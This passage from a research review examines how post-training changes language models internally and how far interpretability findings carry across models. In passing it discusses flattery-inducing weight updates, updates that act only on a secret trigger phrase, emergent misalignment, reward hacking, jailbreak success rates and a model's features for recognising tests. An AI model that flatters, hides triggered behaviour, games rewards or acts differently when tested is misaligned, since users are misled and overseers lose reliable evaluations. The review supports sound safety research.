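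$$z_{j+1} = A_s z_j + b_s + \text{noise}.$$

A table of transition probabilities shows how often one mode follows another. The number of modes is chosen using a criterion that balances better fit against extra parameters.

The study compared four ordinary models with reasoning versions and averaged the results over four sets of questions. Persistence is how often the mode stays the same from one sentence to the next. The effective number of modes gives less weight to rarely used modes. Transition structure measures how much the transition probabilities differ from those of random switching among all modes.

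| Model pair | Persistence | Effective modes | Transition structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.70 to 0.82 | 4.60 to 4.65 | 0.48 to 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.78 to 0.79 | 2.60 to 5.30 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.78 to 0.77 | 3.00 to 5.80 | 0.43 to 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 0.74 to 0.79 | 5.25 to 5.59 | 0.55 to 0.60 |

Despite the paper's title, persistence rose clearly only in the Llama pair. It rose modestly in the 32B Qwen pair and changed little in the two smaller Qwen pairs. Harrasse and colleagues therefore put more weight on transition structure, which rose in all four pairs.

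That measure may add little to the other two columns, though. If a mode continues with probability $p$, and no single switch to another mode has a probability above $1/K$, its distance from random switching is exactly

$$p - \frac{1}{K}.$$

With the effective number of modes as $K$, the formula gives $0.78 - 1/3.00 = 0.45$ for the Qwen-14B pair before reasoning training and $0.77 - 1/5.80 = 0.60$ after it. The reported values are 0.43 and 0.58. The formula comes within 0.02 of all eight values in the table. The rise in transition structure therefore mostly reflects that the reasoning models had more modes or stayed in them longer, and is little evidence that they follow a more definite sequence of modes.

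The increase in modes could come partly from longer text, because reasoning models usually write much longer answers and the criterion can support more modes when there are more sentences to fit. Repeating the fit on equal numbers of sentences would test this. The difference between the models remained when Harrasse and colleagues used only problems that both models had solved, and when they changed how they compressed the states. Shuffling the sentences sharply reduced persistence, so the modes depend on the order of the text.

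The researchers also nudged the base models' states towards the transitions found in the reasoning models, which helped on some hard problems that the base models had consistently failed. This is the study's most direct evidence that the modes matter, but random nudges of the same size might also help with a few problems chosen because the models kept failing them. Another test shuffles the mode labels, which affects only how well the fitted equations predict the states and leaves the language model unchanged.

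The study can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of SFT, because in three of the four pairs the reasoning version learned from text written by DeepSeek-R1, which is a form of SFT. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that RLVR may create persistence by rewarding coherent strategies over many steps. But persistence rose most in Llama, whose reasoning version learned from DeepSeek-R1's text, so learning to imitate long solutions may be enough to create it.

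### Similar weight changes, different behaviour

The differences above are in states and connections, while changes in the weights can look much more alike. In *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, He and Cao (2025) compared instruction tuning with training on long reasoning traces from another model. They decomposed each weight matrix into singular vectors, the directions it reads and writes, and singular values, which measure how strongly it maps each read direction to its matching write direction.

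Both kinds of training scaled the singular values by a nearly uniform factor across layers. They also rotated each matrix's input and output directions in a coordinated way. When He and Cao disrupted this coordination, the models' performance collapsed, so the rotations mattered even though they looked similar across methods. Because both kinds of training can involve SFT, the result does not show that reinforcement learning changes weights in the same way.

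Similar statistics leave plenty of room for different behaviour. Consider the simplest possible update to a weight matrix:

$$\Delta W = \sigma\, u v^\top,$$

where $u$ and $v$ have length 1. Its size is $\sigma$, its rank is 1 and its only non-zero singular value is $\sigma$, whatever $u$ and $v$ are. But its effect on an input $x$ is

$$\Delta W x = \sigma\,(v\cdot x)\,u,$$

which depends on both directions. Suppose that $v$ responds to users who share their own writing. If $u$ points towards praise, the update makes the model flatter them. If $u$ points towards criticism, the model becomes harsher, but the size, rank and singular values of the update are the same.

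Even a large update has no effect on ordinary prompts if $v$ is perpendicular to every state the layer receives in ordinary use. It might matter only for an unusual input, such as a secret trigger phrase.

A comparison of two methods should therefore include the directions of their updates. One simple measure is the cosine similarity between the two weight changes, treating each as a long list of numbers. For updates $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$ and $\sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top$, with positive $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, it equals

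$$(u_1\cdot u_2)(v_1\cdot v_2).$$

In the flattery and criticism example, the cosine is −1 if the two output directions are exact opposites. This measure still treats all inputs alike, so it helps to multiply both updates by the same recorded states and compare the results. Two methods might have nearly the same effect on ordinary text but quite different effects on the prompts where their behaviour differs.

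## Judging whether a finding holds for other models

Most results so far come from studies of one to four models, yet papers often word their conclusions as if they applied to language models in general. To check such a conclusion on a new model, a researcher has to work out which of its layers to examine. Readers also need to know how many models must show a pattern before it counts as general.

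### Layers in models of different depth

The same layer number can mean different things in two models. The usual correction is relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the model's number of layers. Layer 20 is at a relative depth of 62.5% in a 32-layer model but 25% in an 80-layer model, where layer 50 is at 62.5%. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui, 2026) used relative depth to compare probes across seven models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

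Comparing layers by relative depth instead of layer number can change which findings look alike. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, searched three models for an attention head that helps to start a refusal. The best candidates were at layer 17 of 36 in Qwen3-8B (47% depth), layer 13 of 32 in Phi-4-mini (41%) and layer 13 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B (50%). The Phi and Gemma heads have the same layer number, but by relative depth the Gemma head is closer to the Qwen head than to the Phi head.

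The correction assumes that each stage of processing takes up the same fraction of the layers in every model, which may be wrong. Suppose the 32-layer and 80-layer models both take 20 layers to recognise a weak poem. A plot against relative depth would make the larger model appear to do so far earlier, at 25% instead of 62.5%.

The opposite problem can occur near the output. If both models use their last four layers to turn a result into words, this stage begins 91% of the way through the smaller model and 96% of the way through the larger one. A researcher who looked 91% of the way through the larger model would examine layer 73, four layers too early.

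Layer 20 has 12 layers after it in a 32-layer model and 60 in an 80-layer model, so a vector added there can affect five times as many layers in the larger model. Papers should give both the layer's number and the total number of layers, so readers can count from either end.

### Matching layers by similarity

Another approach is to match layers whose hidden states arrange the same texts in a similar way. The researcher runs the texts through both models and computes CKA between every layer of one and every layer of the other. This works even if the states have different numbers of dimensions. The match for layer $l$ of the first model is

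$$k^*(l) = \arg\max_k \; \mathrm{CKA}\left(X^{(l)}, Y^{(k)}\right),$$

where $X^{(l)}$ and $Y^{(k)}$ are the two models' tables of states. These invented scores compare layer 20 of the 32-layer model with four layers of the 80-layer model:

| Layer of the larger model | 20 | 35 | 50 | 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA with layer 20 of the smaller model | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Layer 35 is the best match, but its lead of 0.01 is too small to rule out layer 50, the match by relative depth. Near-ties are common because neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so it is safer to report a range, here roughly layers 35 to 50. Matching each layer separately can also put the matches out of order. For example, layer 21's match may be earlier than layer 20's. Researchers can prevent this by searching for the best set of matches that never goes backwards.

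Ordinary text is better for matching layers across models than prompts that bring out the behaviour, because with those prompts the researcher may match layers using the same pattern the researcher is trying to locate. A high centred kernel alignment (CKA) score doesn't show that two layers do the same job. To test that, the researcher would have to patch or steer both models at the matched layers and see whether the effects agree.

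### How many models a general claim needs

Running more prompts through one model gives a better estimate for that model but says little about any other. Suppose an effect varies between models with a standard deviation of $\sigma_m$ and between prompts with a standard deviation of $\sigma_p$. With $M$ models and $n$ prompts per model, the average effect has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_m^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{Mn}}.$$

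If the standard deviation is $\sigma_m = 0.2$ between models and $\sigma_p = 1$ between prompts within a model, testing three models on 1,000 prompts each gives a standard error of 0.117. Using 100,000 prompts per model lowers it only to 0.115. Using 12 models with 1,000 prompts each halves it to 0.058. Someone who treated the original 3,000 prompts as independent evidence would report a standard error of about 0.02, which is far too small.

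Each model counts as one piece of evidence for a claim about models in general, and each training run counts as one piece of evidence for a claim about what a training method does.

A similar calculation works for patterns that a model either shows or doesn't. If a share $p$ of all models shows the pattern, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen models all show it is $p^n$. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the share at which this chance falls to 5%:

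$$p = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a pattern appears in all three models tested, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the share of models that have it is 37%, so most models could still lack it. The bound rises to 61% for nine models out of ten and 74% for ten out of ten. Reaching 90% takes 29 out of 29.

Even these bounds are optimistic, because published models are not a random sample. Researchers pick models with released weights that fit on their graphics cards. Many of these models are also related. Ten fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, for example, would come from ten training runs but only one pre-trained model.

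### Refusal circuits in three models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested whether a training method has the same internal effect in different models in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, using SFT, ORPO and reasoning-augmented SFT (Ra-SFT). In Ra-SFT, the target response starts by reasoning about whether the request is safe. Each run fully fine-tuned a base model.

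They then used patching on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to find the five layers with the largest effect on refusal, and patched the MLPs and strongest attention heads in those layers. In the table, components with positive numbers promote refusal and those with negative numbers suppress it.

| Model | SFT | Ra-SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | one attention head in layer 30 (−0.33) | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) | spread over several MLPs |
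| Gemma-2-9B | spread evenly over heads and MLPs | MLPs in layers 39 (−0.44) and 37 (+0.25) | spread evenly over heads and MLPs |
| Qwen3-8B | MLPs in the top layers | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) | MLP in layer 32 (+0.48) |

In Llama, the main effect moved from an attention head to MLPs when the method changed, but in Qwen, MLPs dominated under all three methods. Researchers who studied only Llama might have concluded that SFT puts refusal in attention heads, while those who studied only Qwen might have concluded that the method hardly affects which type of component dominates.

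Nguyen and colleagues argue that Ra-SFT produces a distinct kind of refusal circuit in all three models. The table only partly supports this, because the strongest MLP promotes refusal in Llama but suppresses it in Gemma and Qwen. The three models may therefore not have the same kind of circuit.

The refusal directions fit the claim better. In all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the Ra-SFT direction. If the closest pair were random in each model, the same pair would be closest in all three one time in nine, so this agreement alone is at most suggestive. The Ra-SFT direction may also differ simply because a Ra-SFT model writes its reasoning before it refuses, so measurements at the end of the prompt would partly reflect the start of that reasoning.

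The training data differed more between methods than the paper suggests. SFT and Ra-SFT used 16,000 ordinary requests and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO used 11,179 prompts, apparently all from BeaverTails. Jailbreak prompts succeeded 3.4% of the time against the ORPO version of Gemma and 44.2% of the time against the SFT version. The data could contribute to this difference, because training without ordinary requests could by itself make a model refuse more.

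Nguyen and colleagues' steering results also show why an intervention may not have the same effect in another model. Adding a refusal vector at a strength of 10 lowered the Llama SFT model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 35.5% to 0%, while the Gemma SFT model's accuracy stayed at 53–55%. They conclude that safety and general ability overlap more in Llama. But unless the strength is set relative to the size of each model's states, the same value can be a much larger intervention in one model than in another. A vector of length 10 is half as long as a state of length 20, but only a twentieth as long as a state of length 200.

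### Different peak layers in GRAFT

*GRAFT*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML for 2026, reports that the internal effects of preference training peak at different depths in different models. It was probably a workshop paper, since its web address lacks the word "poster", which appears in the addresses of main-conference papers in Hugging Face's *icml 2026* dataset.

*MENTIS* (Saha, Raina and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. Both papers use a quantity called torsion to compare an instruction-tuned checkpoint with a preference-tuned one in four model families. They use the same 20,439 prompts and report the same peaks, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

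To compute torsion, let $C_l$ be a table of the hidden states of a prompt's $T$ tokens at layer $l$, with their average removed. Then

$$M_l = \frac{1}{T}C_l^\top C_{l+1}, \qquad \tau_l = \left\|\frac{M_l - M_l^\top}{2}\right\|_F.$$

If the next layer only doubles every state, $M_l$ is symmetric and the torsion is 0. Rotating the states generally makes it positive. The peak layer is the one where preference training raises torsion most. Saha and colleagues give these values:

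| Model | Peak layer | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 29.6 | 0.8 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 30.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3 | 13.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.2 | 3.1 |

All four models have 32 layers, so converting layer numbers to relative depth wouldn't reduce the differences between their peaks. Tülu-3-8B is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, so it has the same architecture and pre-training as the Llama model, but its peak matches OLMo's. Ai2 developed both Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 with similar post-training recipes, so the peak may depend more on the recipe than on the architecture, although both papers call the peaks architecture-specific.

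The Llama peak is also hard to interpret. Peaks spread evenly over all 32 layers would have a standard deviation of about 9.2. A value of 13.4 is only possible if many prompts peak near the bottom of the network and many others near the top. Layer 20 may therefore be an average of two groups, with few prompts peaking there. If so, it would be a poor place to start patching, although *GRAFT* offers these layers as patching targets.

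The study also illustrates the difference between testing many prompts and testing many models. Safe prompts showed larger changes in torsion than unsafe ones in all four families, with a $p$-value below $10^{-33}$ for OLMo. This is strong evidence about those OLMo checkpoints if the prompts are independent, but Saha and colleagues acknowledge that they are not fully independent. For models in general, four out of four gives a lower bound of only 47% on the share of families that show the effect, even if the four were a random sample. *GRAFT* also suggests that DPO works in fewer dimensions than RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), but *MENTIS* labels only one of the four models RLHF-style.

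### What can stop a result from transferring

The starting model can matter. Malhotra and colleagues found that one summary of the states moved one way in base models and the opposite way in their only instruction-tuned model. Nguyen and colleagues started from base models, while Sinha and colleagues compared six preference methods on models that were already post-trained, so neither study can confirm or contradict the other's findings about ORPO, which both include. In Sinha and colleagues' study, DPO lowered probe scores in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM.

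LoRA and full fine-tuning can give different results on the same data. Drake and Eberstadt's training on insecure code produced more misalignment with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, though the learning rates also differed. In Nghiem and colleagues' runs, drift built up more slowly with LoRA. A timing result from one method may therefore not hold for the other.

Frank provides some of the little available data on scale. A quicker screen of nine more models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, again found heads that may start a refusal. Replacing one such head's output with its output on a matched harmless prompt closed 1.0–4.7% of the gap between the two prompts. Frank doesn't claim that these heads form the same circuit in every model. In each of four same-generation pairs, the strongest single head had less effect in the larger model.

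Large models may still refuse in the same way as small ones, but with more heads involved. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, and a model with 80 layers of 64 heads has 5,120. Tests on single heads may therefore miss more as models grow. An intervention that changes internal measurements may also leave behaviour unchanged. When Frank disabled the main candidate head in Phi-4-mini, the model still refused all 30 test prompts.

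There is some evidence that results can transfer from a small model to a larger one. Deng and colleagues' simulator of reward hacking, fitted to a 0.6B model, predicted fairly well when reward hacking would begin in a 4B model. But both models were from the Qwen3 family, and the prediction concerned behaviour rather than hidden states.

Mixture-of-experts models raise a different problem. Each layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The MLP's contribution becomes

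$$m = \sum_{e \in E(h)} g_e(h)\, f_e(h),$$

where $E(h)$ is the set of chosen experts, $f_e$ is an expert's output and $g_e$ is its weight. Suppose the router picks one expert and scores two of them 0.51 and 0.49. A tiny change in the state can reverse the order and send the token through different weights. Drift could therefore jump at one layer even if training barely changed any expert, and a patched state could activate experts that neither original run used.

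There is little direct evidence on how much a mixture-of-experts design affects whether a finding holds. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' "going badly" direction worked in Qwen3.6-27B but not in GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, though the two also differ in their training. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, only two instruct models became misaligned with both seeds after training on insecure code. Both were mixture-of-experts models, but they were also the largest. Testing the effect of the design would require dense and mixture-of-experts models of similar ability, trained on the same data.

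A pattern caused by the training data can look like a property of the training method. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found clear traces after narrow training but little or no trace after ordinary chat training. In the failed replication of the emergent-misalignment transition, much of the rapid realignment was due to the length of the safe answers.

Chance differences between training runs also limit what can be concluded from one run. In Deng and colleagues' runs, the point at which reward hacking began varied considerably when only the seed changed. Nguyen and colleagues used one seed throughout, and their resampling tests varied the prompts but not the training. Even when a single Gemma ORPO checkpoint was evaluated again with the same hardware and settings, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

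### What outsiders cannot test on closed models

How far outsiders can check a finding depends on what the developer releases:

| Available to outsiders | What they can test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | behaviour of the finished model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Base and finished weights | combined internal effect of all post-training | Llama 3.1 |
| Weights after each stage, data and code | effect of each stage, and onsets and seeds by repeating the training | OLMo 2 |

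The developers of closed frontier models publish neither weights nor intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can't measure drift, fit a probe, patch a state or find out when an internal change happened. They also can't run a control with different data or a different seed. Anthropic reported that features for recognising tests became more active while it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, but outsiders can't repeat the measurement without its help.

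Outsiders can still test predictions about a closed model's behaviour. If work on open models suggests that some kind of training makes a model flatter users who share their own writing, anyone can check whether a closed model does the same. A positive result wouldn't show that the cause is the same, because different internal changes can produce the same answers. A developer could help check whether the internal changes match by running a published analysis on its own checkpoints and releasing the measurements for each layer, or by letting outside researchers run it.

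### A checklist for claims of generality

- How many separately pre-trained models show the pattern, and how many did the researchers test without finding it?
- How many training runs are there per model, and do the error bars cover differences between runs or only between prompts?
- Do the models being compared differ only in the factor named in the claim, such as training method or size?
- Does the paper give each layer's number and the model's total, and does the pattern survive another way of matching layers?
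- Did the researchers fix the layer, direction and threshold before testing new models?
- Is the pattern absent from a control run on unrelated data?
- Did an intervention have the predicted effect on behaviour in every model, or only in one?
- Does the claim stay within the sizes, starting models, designs and fine-tuning methods that the study covered?
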